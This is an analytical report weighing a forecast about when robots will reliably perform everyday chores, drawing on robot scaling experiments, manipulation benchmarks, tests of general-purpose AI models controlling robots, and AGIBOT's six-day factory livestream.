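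The models learned different skills at very different points along this smooth curve. In simulated kitchens, they learned to move the gripper to a chosen position after about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, and to do so while holding an object after about three times as many. They began to improve at reaching around an obstacle at about 10^21. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10^22, after which all of them began to succeed. The error curve had no kink at that point that would have shown pushing was about to work.

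Yao could fairly cite this as a step-up. But the pushing test was lenient, since the object only had to move towards its target. The experiment also increased computation and model size while reusing the same recordings, so it doesn't measure the effect of collecting more data. Zholus and colleagues think their models are now so close to the floor that further progress will probably need more varied recordings.

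Scale alone wasn't always enough. In the first version of the obstacle test, larger models often did worse than smaller ones, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a billion. The team traced this to training the models to predict only two steps ahead. When it extended the predictions to ten steps and used sharper images, larger models reliably outperformed smaller ones. On a real robot arm, progress was more gradual than in simulation. Even very small models sometimes succeeded, and the 8-billion-parameter model had success rates of 67% at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking up and placing an object.

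### Xiaomi's test in unfamiliar places

Xiaomi's experiment is the most relevant to Yao's forecast because it measured completed chores in places the robot had never seen. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports pre-training copies of the 5-billion-parameter version of the model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of about 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper data. The researchers gave each copy the same post-training, then had it store shoes, pack a bag, organize a table and tidy a sofa. The post-training data included these four tasks, but the rooms and objects were new.

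A copy with no pre-training on movements succeeded in 26% of attempts. Pre-training on an eighth of the data, about 2,500 hours, raised this to 53%, and the full 20,000 hours raised it to 75%. The robot improved most at storing shoes, where its success rate rose from 0% to 75%. More than half of the overall gain came from the first eighth of the data, and the last doubling added only six percentage points. The researchers nevertheless saw no sign of saturation.

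Xiaomi also varied the size of the model while keeping all 20,000 hours of data. The version with about 2 billion parameters succeeded in 61% of attempts, the 5-billion version in 75% and the 10-billion version in 79%. Size helped most with shoes, where success rose from 58% to 92%. With the sofa, the two larger models performed almost equally well. Xiaomi's smallest model did reasonably well, unlike Generalist's, but it was trained on far less data, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

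We can use these figures for a rough extrapolation of our own, which Xiaomi did not make. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, failures fell from 47% to 25% while the data grew eightfold. If failures follow a power law, the exponent is

ln(25/47) / ln(8) ≈ −0.30

The result at 10,000 hours is a partial check on this trend, which gives a success rate of 69% there, matching what Xiaomi measured. If the trend continued, 80% success would take about twice the data, or 42,000 hours, and 90% would take about twenty times the data, or some 400,000 hours.

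That is encouraging for Yao's prediction. Generalist reported having more than 500,000 hours of recordings by April 2026, so the industry may already have enough to reach the top of the milestone's range on these four tasks. On the same trend, Xiaomi's full set of 100,000 hours would give about 85%.

The estimate is fragile, though. If the true success rate at 20,000 hours were 72% instead of 75%, reaching 90% would take about 1.2 million hours. If it were 78%, it would take about 170,000. Errors of that size are common in tests of real robots, since each attempt takes time and someone has to reset the room. The calculation also assumes that enough data could eliminate every failure. If at least one attempt in ten fails for a reason that more recordings can't fix, such as a gripper that can't hold a particular shoe, the robot will never get past 90%.

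The bigger limitation is that Xiaomi tested only four tasks and showed its robot how to do each of them during post-training. The extra pre-training therefore helped the robot cope with new rooms and objects, which is only part of what the milestone requires. The experiment did not measure how much data a robot would need to do hundreds of chores, including some that nobody had demonstrated. Yao's figures suggest that he expects this to be far harder. On Xiaomi's trend, 100 million hours of data would raise success on the four tasks to about 98%, while he expects the same amount to raise success on common tasks to 70% or 80%.

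### The price of precision

Some everyday jobs also need more accurate movements than storing shoes. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied precise movement in simulation, where they could run tens of thousands of attempts. A robot arm with two cameras learned from recorded demonstrations to put a square peg into a hole. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations and the clearance between the peg and the hole, and trained a new model each time.

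At every clearance, the failure rate followed a power law:

log(1 − S) = a·log(N) + b

S is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and a and b are fitted constants. The exponent a moved towards zero as the fit became tighter, which made each improvement more expensive. To cut failures to a tenth, the number of demonstrations must grow by a factor of 10^(1/|a|):

| Clearance | Exponent a | Growth in demonstrations for a tenth of the failures |
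|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 25 times |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 53 times |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 110 times |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 720 times |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 180,000 times |

Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% by adding more data is feasible when the fit is loose, but not when the clearance is 4 mm. A key in a lock or a charger in a phone has much less clearance than that. The researchers found the same pattern when the robot stacked narrow blocks and when it rolled a ball into a target area.

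A second formula describes how many demonstrations the robot needs for a fixed success rate as the required precision P gets finer:

log(N) = m/(P − c) + n

P is the clearance in millimetres, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the limit of the whole system. As P approaches c, the first term grows without bound. For peg insertion, c was 2.35 mm. On the fitted curve for 50% success, tightening the clearance from 10 mm to 5 mm takes about eight times as many demonstrations. Tightening it from 4 mm to 3 mm, which is outside the range the researchers tested, would take about 3,000 times as many.

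The limit depends on the robot and the demonstrations. Removing the robot's wrist camera worsened the limit from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. Simpler demonstrations improved it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations came from a program that made small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. A second program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts were better to learn from because the movements were less ambiguous. This complicates Spirit AI's case for "dirty data", at least for jobs that depend on a single precise movement.

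These exponents don't apply directly to models like Xiaomi's, because Xu and colleagues trained a small model from scratch for each task and never used a physical robot. They also tested only imitation learning, whereas AGIBOT also uses reinforcement learning. Yao says that 100 robots training together can learn in minutes what took one robot several days. This could be a much cheaper way to gain precision than collecting demonstrations, but it prepares robots for a particular job, so it helps a factory robot more than it helps one that has to do whatever people ask.

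### How much new information an hour contains

Scaling laws for text usually treat all units of data as equally informative, but *Physical AI* argues that this doesn't work for robot recordings. The images within a recording are repetitive, and so are recordings of the same task in the same room. Training on a large robot dataset is therefore partly like training on a small one many times. Language models' gains from repeated text shrink quickly after about four passes. If the same is true of movements, the total hours of recordings will overstate how much a robot can learn from them.

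Companies can respond by recording in more places. A 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, summarized in *Physical AI*, found that robots' performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of different environments and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, extra demonstrations in places the data already covered stopped helping. Using this result, four people collected enough recordings in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time at two tasks in new places. These findings strongly support collecting varied data, and they also suggest that a modest dataset can be enough for a narrow goal.

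When Xiaomi trained on an eighth of its data, the smaller set probably covered fewer homes and objects as well as fewer hours. The rise from 53% to 75% may have come more from the added places than from the added hours. In that case, another million hours of data would help Yao most if they came from new places.

### When lower error doesn't mean more success

GEN-0's scaling law describes prediction error, which has predicted task success poorly in some experiments. In robomimic, an earlier study, the version of a model with the lowest error on new recordings succeeded significantly less often than the best version. Xu and colleagues also found that movement error didn't reliably match success, and counted completed tasks instead.

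Other results do link lower error to better performance. In *RoboJEPA*, the two generally went together, except on the obstacle test before the team changed its training. Xiaomi's error also fell and its success rates rose as the data grew. The best example from outside robot manipulation is self-driving. According to *Physical AI*, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance in simulated driving improved as prediction error fell.

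Error therefore seems useful for comparing models of the same kind trained in the same way, but it is much less useful for predicting how many chores a robot will complete. So Xiaomi's 75%, from only 20,000 hours of data, is better evidence for Yao's prediction than Generalist's error curve, even though Generalist had more than ten times as much data.

### Learning dexterity without touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, made a more basic objection in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. People depend on touch to use their hands, and they can feel an object begin to slip and tighten their grip before they could see it move. Brooks argued that companies can't teach robots to do this with video and recorded movements, because the recordings leave out the forces and sensations that guided the person's hand. In his view,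 earlier successes with speech and images relied on good ways of capturing those signals, and robotics has no comparable tradition for touch.

If he is right, a scaling law would show an error floor, because more hours of data would reduce only the errors that cameras can help with. The objection applies to handheld-gripper data as well as video, because the grippers record no forces unless someone adds touch sensors, as *Physical AI* notes.

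The strongest counterevidence comes from Xiaomi's shoe-handling task, which involves a lot of contact. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that contact-heavy tasks gained the most from pre-training on recordings from cameras and handheld grippers. Vision can evidently replace touch for some jobs, perhaps because a camera near the gripper can show an object shifting or bending. Xu and colleagues' wrist-camera result is consistent with this explanation, since a closer view allowed a tighter fit.

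But picking up a shoe with a simple gripper takes much less dexterity than fastening a small button or finding a key in a pocket, where the hand blocks any camera's view of what it is doing. The more such jobs count as "common, everyday tasks", the stronger Brooks's argument against Yao is. A robot could reach 80% on a list made up mostly of tidying and carrying without ever learning to fasten buttons or find keys. Companies can add touch sensors to their grippers, but the million hours that Maniformer and others have already recorded without them would still lack touch data. A direct test would train the same model on growing amounts of data, with and without touch, and check whether the version without touch levels off at a lower success rate.

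## Tests in unfamiliar places and on new tasks

The scaling experiments show robots improving, but not how far today's best models are from 80% to 90% success on common tasks. Success rates depend heavily on what the robot has seen before the test. The test may involve a familiar task in a familiar room, a familiar task in a new room, or a new task with either a little practice or none. A new task with no practice is the closest match to the GPT-3.5 milestone, because people gave ChatGPT questions without first training it to answer them.

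### Trained tasks in familiar places

On a job they have practised, the best robots already exceed the milestone's success rate. Generalist published results in April 2026 for its GEN-1 model on three jobs, using about one hour of robot data for each:

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

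GEN-1 came out five months after GEN-0, so reliability improved quickly. GEN-1 is also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0.

Generalist also filmed long runs, including more than 100 phones and 1,800 blocks packed in a row without anyone stepping in. A robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of 100 straight successes (0.97^100), so a run of that length is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The 1,800 blocks are much stronger evidence. But "without intervention" allows the robot to drop something and pick it up again, and the company chose which tasks and runs to publish. It acknowledges that not all the tasks it tried reached these rates, so the 99% success rate applies to its best tasks rather than a typical one.

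Spirit AI's result sounds closer to the milestone. According to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, the company's robots have a 90% success rate on simple tasks in "structured living-room environments". The story doesn't list the tasks, give the number of attempts or report whether the robots had trained in those rooms. Gao Yang, the company's chief scientist, said robots still have difficulty with unseen tasks and with fine movements such as unscrewing a bottle cap.

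Success rates can be far lower when outsiders choose the tasks. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that academics built with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, including stacking bowls, hanging mugs and plugging in a charger. The researchers trained ten models on 100 demonstrations of each task, then gave each model ten attempts per task, restoring the same layout of objects every time. The best model, π0.5 from the American startup Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 attempts, while Spirit AI's Spirit v1.5 succeeded once.

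The robots were physically capable of the work, because expert operators steering them succeeded every time. The researchers meant the tasks to be challenging, which must explain some of the gap between Spirit AI's 90% and its model's single success. Spirit AI may also have used a newer model in its living rooms, and it knows how to train its own models better than an outside team does. Neither figure measures how well its robots would do on a fair sample of household chores.

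### Trained tasks in new places

Xiaomi's scores of 75% to 79% on four chores in unseen homes are close to the bottom of the milestone's range. Physical Intelligence had attempted something similar a year earlier with π0.5, which it introduced in April 2025. It designed the model for entirely new homes and called the result "far from perfect". Developers usually tested VLAs, including Physical Intelligence's own previous model, in places that closely matched the training data, the company said at the time.

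The company also retrained π0.5 without some of its data to see which data mattered. On tests it classed as close to the training data, the full model succeeded 83% of the time and followed the instruction 86% of the time. Physical Intelligence reports that the instruction-following rate fell to 66% without recordings that stationary robots had made in many other homes, so data from different machines evidently helped.

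Without that variety, models can score much lower when the scene changes, as RoboDojo shows. For 12 of its simulated tasks, half the attempts take place in a standard scene and half in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. Chen and colleagues scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with credit for partial progress. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which led the benchmark in July, fell from 22.0 in the standard scene to 1.6 in the altered ones. Spatial Forcing, a model with extra training in spatial relationships, fell from 21.3 to 7.0. AGIBOT's GO-1 scored 3.2 in the standard scene and almost zero in the altered ones.

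These models had seen the 12 tasks only in the standard scene. The benchmark's training set also included 100 recordings of simple movements in varied scenes, but these were not enough to prevent the collapse. Xiaomi had thousands of hours of robot data from a range of homes. The two results support Yao's emphasis on collecting data in many places, at least for chores that somebody has already demonstrated.

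### New tasks after a little practice

A household robot could be useful without already knowing every chore if it could learn new ones quickly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a test of this on four tasks that Xiaomi had kept out of its robot data: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. After training on 36 hours of recordings, an average of nine hours per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5 trained on the same data.

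Xiaomi made only ten attempts at each task. Thirty successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 86%. For the printer alone, where the robot succeeded seven times out of ten, the range is roughly 40% to 89%. The test is good evidence that Xiaomi's model learned faster than π0.5, but it is too small to show whether the model has reached 80%.

A larger independent test came out in November. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five publicly available VLAs on four kinds of robot, with five tasks for each robot. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each task where it would be tested, trained all five models on them, and gave each model 25 attempts.

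π0.5 did very well on a two-armed robot called YAM, averaging 93.6%. It succeeded every time at sweeping up with a dustpan, taking a bowl out of a microwave and clearing a table, although it stacked paper cups only 72% of the time. The best averages on two kinds of single-armed robot were 84% and 82%. So independent testers have now found success rates within the milestone's range, but only on narrow sets of tasks, in places that the robots had trained in. The choice of model mattered a lot too, since the other four averaged between 20% and 75% on YAM with the same demonstrations.

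The fourth robot was a walking humanoid, Unitree's G1, which the researchers tested in real homes in Malaysia. It had to put a plate in a dish rack, carry a box to a table, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up keys. The five models failed all of their 125 attempts. The best model completed 23% of the steps on average.

These tasks were harder than the ones given to the robot arms. In most of them the G1 had to walk, turn or squat as well as use its hands, and it often had to pass an object from one hand to the other. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the tasks and places differed between robots, so we can't tell from the results how much of the failure was due to the humanoid body. A wheeled robot such as AGIBOT's G2 would avoid some of the difficulty because it doesn't balance on two legs. But success on robot arms is weak evidence of how well humanoids that must also walk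 will do.

### New combinations and new objects

Most chores combine skills that a robot may already have. RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark with 365 kitchen tasks and more than 2,500 kitchens, tests whether a robot can combine them in new ways. Models train on 100 demonstrations per task. The standard test has 18 single-skill tasks, 16 longer tasks from the training data, and 16 tasks that combine familiar skills in ways the model has never seen.

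*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports an average of 57.4%, with 80.2% on single skills, 57.1% on familiar combinations and 32.1% on new ones. The average would be higher if the benchmark had more single-skill tasks, so the score on new combinations is the most informative for Yao's forecast. That score is much better than the previous best of 14.9% and π0.5's 1.2%.

Part of the drop comes from failures adding up over the steps of a chore, as in the table-clearing example. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete a five-step chore only 59% of the time (0.9^5). To complete the chore 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time.

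The same reasoning applies to Xiaomi's results. At 80.2% per skill, two skills in a row would succeed 64% of the time and three would succeed 52%. The 57.1% for familiar combinations falls between these, so accumulated failures could explain it. But the 32.1% for new combinations would require about five skills in a row. Unless the new combinations are roughly twice as long as the familiar ones, the model must also be worse at performing skills in an order it hasn't practised.

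In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of novelty separately in simulation. They trained π0.5 on 70 single-arm tasks. Its success rate was 62.8% on those tasks, 55.4% with new examples of familiar objects, 46.7% with new combinations of steps, and 26.4% with new categories of object.

The researchers also checked whether the robot was failing to move properly or doing the wrong job. Every scene contained other objects that it could have moved instead, so they calculated

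L = S / (S + D)

where S is the rate at which the robot completed the requested task and D is the rate at which it completed a different one. For the tasks in its training, L was 88%. For new categories of object it was 44%, which means that when the robot completed anything at all, it was usually the wrong thing. Better finger control wouldn't fix this, because the model wasn't connecting an unfamiliar word to the right object.

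Physical Intelligence has reported more encouraging results on real robots. Its *π0.7* (2026) describes the "first signs" of a model recombining skills to do things that weren't in its training data, such as using new kitchen appliances. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* adds that π0.7 folded T-shirts with 80% success on an industrial two-armed robot for which the company had no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well on their first try with that robot. This is impressive, but it tested a familiar task on a new robot, since the model had already learned to fold laundry on other machines.

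The wording of an instruction can greatly affect the results of such tests. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can…*, a researcher recalls that an early experiment with an air fryer succeeded 5% of the time. The team spent about half an hour improving its explanation of the task, and the rate rose to 95%. Early ChatGPT users also had to rephrase their questions, so this doesn't disqualify π0.7. But a success rate measured with the developers' best wording may be much higher than what a customer would get.

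### What simulation does to the numbers

Simulation lets researchers run thousands of attempts, which largely solves the small-sample problem, but it can also make models look better or worse than they are. On LIBERO, a popular older benchmark, the best models succeed more than 98% of the time. However, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboLab* that its training and test scenes are often nearly identical. A high score may therefore show only that a model has learned the benchmark.

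Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tried to avoid this by testing models trained only on recordings from real robots. Their benchmark has 120 simulated household tasks in which a robot arm picks up and places objects. π0.5 scored highest, with 28.0% overall and 13.5% on the most complex tasks. It scored 66% when the instruction involved counting objects and 10% when the task required working out how an object could be used.

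Simulated tests may instead understate a model's ability. A model trained only on real kitchens can fail because of simulated images or small errors in the physics, so some of its failures might not happen in a real home. The researchers found that their benchmark's results correlated with those of real tests. That makes simulation useful for comparing models, but a model that scores 28% in a simulator won't necessarily score 28% in a real kitchen.

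Human results are a better standard of comparison. Expert operators using virtual-reality equipment, each with more than 1,000 hours of practice, succeeded in 76% of attempts at RoboDojo's simulated tasks. There is therefore no reason to expect that a robot must reach 80% on that benchmark before it is useful at home, but the best model in the July paper scored 8.8%.

### RoboColosseum's open track

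In an ideal test, strangers would give robots tasks in ordinary places. RoboArena, which Atreya and colleagues launched in 2025, was an early attempt at this. Evaluators at seven academic institutions made up their own tasks and ran 612 comparisons, each between two anonymous models. The project used only one type of robot arm, and its main purpose was to rank models, which doesn't show whether any of them is good enough.

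Nguyen and colleagues extended this approach in RoboColosseum's open track. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. An operator thought of a feasible task using the objects at hand, wrote an instruction and rated the difficulty from 1 to 10. Two models then attempted the task on the same robot, one after the other, without the operator knowing which was which. None of the models had been trained for the particular task.

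The models succeeded in 30.7% of attempts on the easiest tasks, rated 1 to 4, and in 0.4% of attempts on those rated 9 or 10. The researchers also sorted the tasks into six categories, such as opening and closing things or handling cloth, and no model had a success rate above 13% in any category.

These are the most relevant figures for the breadth that Yao predicts, and they are a long way from 80%. To compare models that had faced different tasks, Nguyen and colleagues used a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

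P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. As a rough calculation of our own, we can apply the formula as if all the attempts in a difficulty group were alike. A success rate of 30.7% means that ability is 0.81 below difficulty, and 80% requires it to be 1.39 above, so ability would have to rise by 2.2. The same rise would increase success on the hardest tasks from 0.4% to only about 3.5%. Reaching 80% on those would take a rise three times as large.

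So the date of the milestone depends heavily on which tasks count as common and everyday. One or two large advances might be enough if the list consists of tasks the operators considered easy, but they would make little visible difference if it includes many of the chores rated 9 or 10.

The open track probably understates what the best companies can do, because it included only robot models that anyone can download, which left out GEN-1 and π0.7. Mistakes in the setup can also lower a model's results. While preparing the other part of the benchmark, the researchers found that one training configuration made NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 produce the same output regardless of its visual input. They changed the configuration, but less obvious mistakes could go unnoticed.

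RoboColosseum also provides direct evidence that breadth and reliability are different abilities. On the Franka, a research-grade robot arm, π0.5 was the worst of the five VLAs at tasks it hadn't trained for and the best after 100 demonstrations, while G0.5 went from second place to last. Across the three kinds of robot arm, the two rankings had little or no relationship. This result is tentative because there were only five models and each part used different tasks, but it is a good reason not to infer breadth from a high success rate on a trained job, such as AGIBOT's 99.99% in a factory.

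### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

Three of the eight models in the open track were general-purpose AI systems that the researchers hadn't trained to control robots, and two of them did better than the VLAs. In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA, the general-purpose model made more progress 394 times and the VLA 265 times, with 242 ties. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of its VLA opponents by 12 percentage points of progress and GPT-6 Astra by 11, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5.

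In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already studied GPT-6 Astra in more detail that September. They had it control a simulated two-armed robot on all 42 of RoboDojo's tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Each attempt lasted up to 100 turns. At every turn, Astra received three current camera images and the current positions of the arms, then gave a new position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software without machine learning worked out how to move the joints.

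Astra succeeded in 22.5% of its 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 robot models on the public leaderboard at the time. The best of those, DM0.5, had 19.3%. Xiaomi's model had 13.9%, and only 3.6% on open-ended instructions. RoboDojo's five groups of tasks show how differently a language model and a robot model perform:

| Group | What the robot has to do | Xiaomi | GPT-6 Astra | Human operators |
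|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Do trained tasks in standard and altered scenes | 17.0% | 30.5% | 87.8% |
| Precision | Make accurate movements, such as putting tubes in narrow holes | 18.8% | 4.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | Complete many steps in order, such as sorting objects | 23.7% | 8.3% | 74.3% |
| Memory | Use something it saw earlier, such as an object that has left on a conveyor | 6.6% | 38.7% | 74.3% |
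| Open | Follow instructions for tasks that weren't in the training data | 3.6% | 31.0% | 79.8% |

Astra's strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse of a VLA's. It arranged blocks to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while the best robot model managed under 5%. But it built a tower only 2% of the time, compared with 79% for the best robot model. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra could identify the tile it needed but never completed the task, while the best robot model completed it 90% of the time.

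The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Astra received a written description of each task and how it would be scored, along with general advice about operating the robot, and the 40 robot models did not. That help can't explain the whole result, because an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had the same setup and succeeded less than 1% of the time.

Astra is also far from safe. Zhang and colleagues started testing it on real robots but stopped after it repeatedly issued unreasonable movement commands, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. It is also slow because it has to process the images before each movement, and in simulation it missed objects on a moving conveyor. On 340 matched attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when it was first given images of a demonstration, and to 12.9% when it was first given a written description of one.

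Later work suggests that the strength with unfamiliar instructions is real. Wilcox and colleagues tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1-Sol, on the two-armed version of their benchmark, again without robot training. It succeeded in 42.8% of attempts overall, against 48.7% for π0.5. With new categories of object, it succeeded in 52.4%, against 26.1% for the best robot model, so it didn't show the drop seen in the VLAs. It was much worse at passing objects between hands (26.5%) and at using things with doors or drawers (13.1%).

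Yao's forecast assumes that robots need their own equivalent of GPT-3.5, which will emerge once companies have collected enough data about the physical world. These results weaken that assumption. OpenAI may have included some robot data in GPT-6 Astra's original training, but the model beat specialized ones at following unfamiliar instructions without any further robot training. Some of the breadth that robots lack may therefore come from advances in general AI, whose timing doesn't depend on how many hours of data Maniformer records.

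Robot companies can benefit from this, since a VLA is built on a vision-language model and a better one should help it connect words to objects. They could also use a general model to decide what to do and a robot model to control the movements. AGIBOT's GO-3 Preview has already overtaken Astra on RoboDojo, so the lead of general-purpose models may not last. If these approaches work well together, robots could become broadly competent before Yao's window opens in 2029. But Astra scored 4% on precise tasks and damaged real equipment, which suggests that carrying out a task is harder than knowing what to do, and robots still seem to need practice of their own to learn it.

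## AGIBOT's six-day factory livestream

From 23 to 28 June 2026, AGIBOT livestreamed eight of its wheeled G2 robots working on a tablet production line in the eastern Chinese city of Nanchang. The line belongs to Longcheer, which makes devices for brands such as Xiaomi, Samsung and Lenovo. When the broadcast ended, AGIBOT (2026) reported that the robots had performed 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, and that the line had produced 17,625 tablets.

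The robots made almost six times as many attempts as the models in RoboColosseum's open track, but they had practised their job for months. By AGIBOT's figure, they failed fewer than ten times, whereas at the 80% to 90% success rate of the GPT-3.5 milestone they would have failed about 6,500 to 13,000 times.

### The job at the four stations

The robots worked on the last part of the line, where each tablet goes through four tests before it leaves the factory. 证券时报's *智元加速“部署态”规模化落地 开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖机器人作业直播* lists them as multimedia interface, audio, radiated spurious emissions and coupling tests. The first two cover parts such as the screen and speakers, the third checks for radio signals at frequencies the tablet shouldn't use, and the fourth checks its wireless performance.

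The robot's job was almost the same at every station. It picked a tablet off the moving belt, turned, placed it in a test machine and exchanged signals with the machine. After the test, it took the tablet out and put it back on the line, sorting good tablets from faulty ones. The machines, not the robots, tested the tablets, although some reports say the robots "inspected" them.

Placing the tablet is the hardest step. In National Business Daily's *从跳舞打拳到进厂干活* (2026), Zhang Long, a deputy general manager in Longcheer's robotics business, explained how the robot does it. A low-resolution camera near the gripper reads QR codes on the belt and the test machines to find the approximate position. The robot then relies on a sensor that measures the force of contact. Through reinforcement learning, it has learned to detect when a tablet isn't going in properly, lift it out and try again. This slightly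 supports Brooks's view that precise work needs touch.

The tablets, machines and order of work in the factory were all known in advance, and engineers could stick a code on anything the robot had to find. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have none of this help.

### What led up to the livestream

AGIBOT had already held a three-hour broadcast in July 2025 of its robots working at Fulin P.M.'s car-parts factory in Mianyang. According to Jiefang Daily's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers*, AGIBOT's two-armed A2-W robots moved more than 800 boxes per shift between assembly stations with almost no errors. Fulin then ordered nearly 100 of them, so these broadcasts can help sell the robots as well as test them.

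The G2 came to Longcheer in December 2025 and spent its first months on a secondary line (Zhang, *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, 2026). In mid-March it joined the main line at the multimedia station. By May, eight robots covered all four stations (Gasgoo, *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines*, 2026). Yao told an interviewer for the Shanghai Municipal Government that the first workstation took about four months to set up and later ones took one to two weeks.

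On 14 April, AGIBOT broadcast an eight-hour shift. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks completed without an error. Other accounts differ on the number of robots and the success rate. Yi's *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes a single robot with "no major failure" and a success rate above 99.5%. Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026) counts four robots and puts the rate above 99.9%. Shanghai Observer's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026) reports two robots and no mistakes.

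More than one robot probably did the work. At 18 to 20 seconds per operation, a robot can complete at most 200 an hour, and the broadcast averaged 285. The lower success rates may include earlier work on the line. But even 2,283 successes in a row are weak evidence for a 99.99% success rate. Robots that failed once in every 760 tasks, 13 times the failure rate AGIBOT reported in June, would have about a 5% chance of such a run.

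AGIBOT (2026) announced the dates of the longer livestream on 5 June, so it couldn't choose its best six days afterwards, but it did have time to prepare. According to Ang, Yao said in Macau that reaching 99.99% had taken a month of eight-hour sessions in the middle of the night. That is hard to reconcile with AGIBOT's statement, which 证券时报 published on the first day, that the livestream involved no rehearsal. Factories normally test equipment before they rely on it, so the preparation doesn't discredit the result. But it does mean the robots didn't achieve 99.99% when they first arrived, and a buyer would have to count that month as part of the cost.

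### Two stacked tablets

Just after the livestream began, communication failed between a robot and a test machine. The machine didn't close its door when commanded, which interrupted the test, Shanghai Observer reports. A tablet then failed to move to the next station, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to separate them. The robot reported the fault and worked at another station until the machine recovered. The incident lasted about two minutes and lowered the success rate from 100% to about 99.96%.

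The running success rate was probably a share of tasks, not of finished tablets. One failure in about 2,500 attempts gives a success rate of 99.96%. The robots averaged about 1,000 tasks an hour, so they would have reached 2,500 tasks two and a half hours into the first day. Finishing 2,500 tablets would have taken about nine hours, which doesn't fit a fault that happened early on.

AGIBOT's first-day figures don't include the fault. 高 (2026), in *智元精灵G2开启全球首个3C产线质检工段全覆盖真实作业直播*, quotes the company's total of 3,086 pieces in 10 hours, 12 minutes and 47 seconds, with 100% success. If the tablets did get stuck that day, AGIBOT may have left the incident out because it blamed the test machine. The people waiting further down the line would have lost the same two minutes whatever the cause. With so few failures, leaving one out can noticeably change the final success rate.

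Li Long, general manager of Longcheer's robotics business, was not troubled by the fault and told Shanghai Observer he would be glad if every problem came out during the livestream. In just over 100 days on the main line, the engineers had found and fixed about 60 problems. Robots had bumped into each other after misreading their sensors, changes in the surroundings had thrown off their positioning, and mismatched communication protocols had caused commands to get lost. The faultless April broadcast took place during those same 100 days, so one shift without faults doesn't show that a system is free of problems.

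### How many failures 99.99% allows

AGIBOT didn't give the number of failures in its closing statement, but we can work out the range. A success rate that rounds to 99.99% lies between 99.985% and 99.995%, so between 0.005% and 0.015% of the tasks failed:

64,828 × 0.00005 ≈ 3.2

64,828 × 0.00015 ≈ 9.7

That means 4 to 9 failures. Some reports apply the percentage to a different total. 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026), for example, refers to 17,625 operations, which is AGIBOT's figure for the output of the line. This would reduce the number of failures to one or two:

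| Attempts counted | Total | Failures | Line time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 64,828 | 4 to 9 | 7 to 16 hours |
| Tablets | 17,625 | 1 or 2 | 32 to 64 hours |

The first row is more likely to be right, because AGIBOT calls the figure a task success rate. There were about 3.7 tasks per tablet, close to the number of stations, so a task probably means loading and unloading one tablet at one station. If so, between one in 2,000 and one in 4,400 tablets had a failed task.

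With so few failures, the robots' long-run average under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 failures per 64 hours. Even 17 failures would mean a success rate of about 99.97%, so luck doesn't explain the high rate. But the rate depends on what counts as a success, which AGIBOT didn't define in its closing statement. It may have counted tablets that the robot had to lift out and place again.

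### Output and working hours

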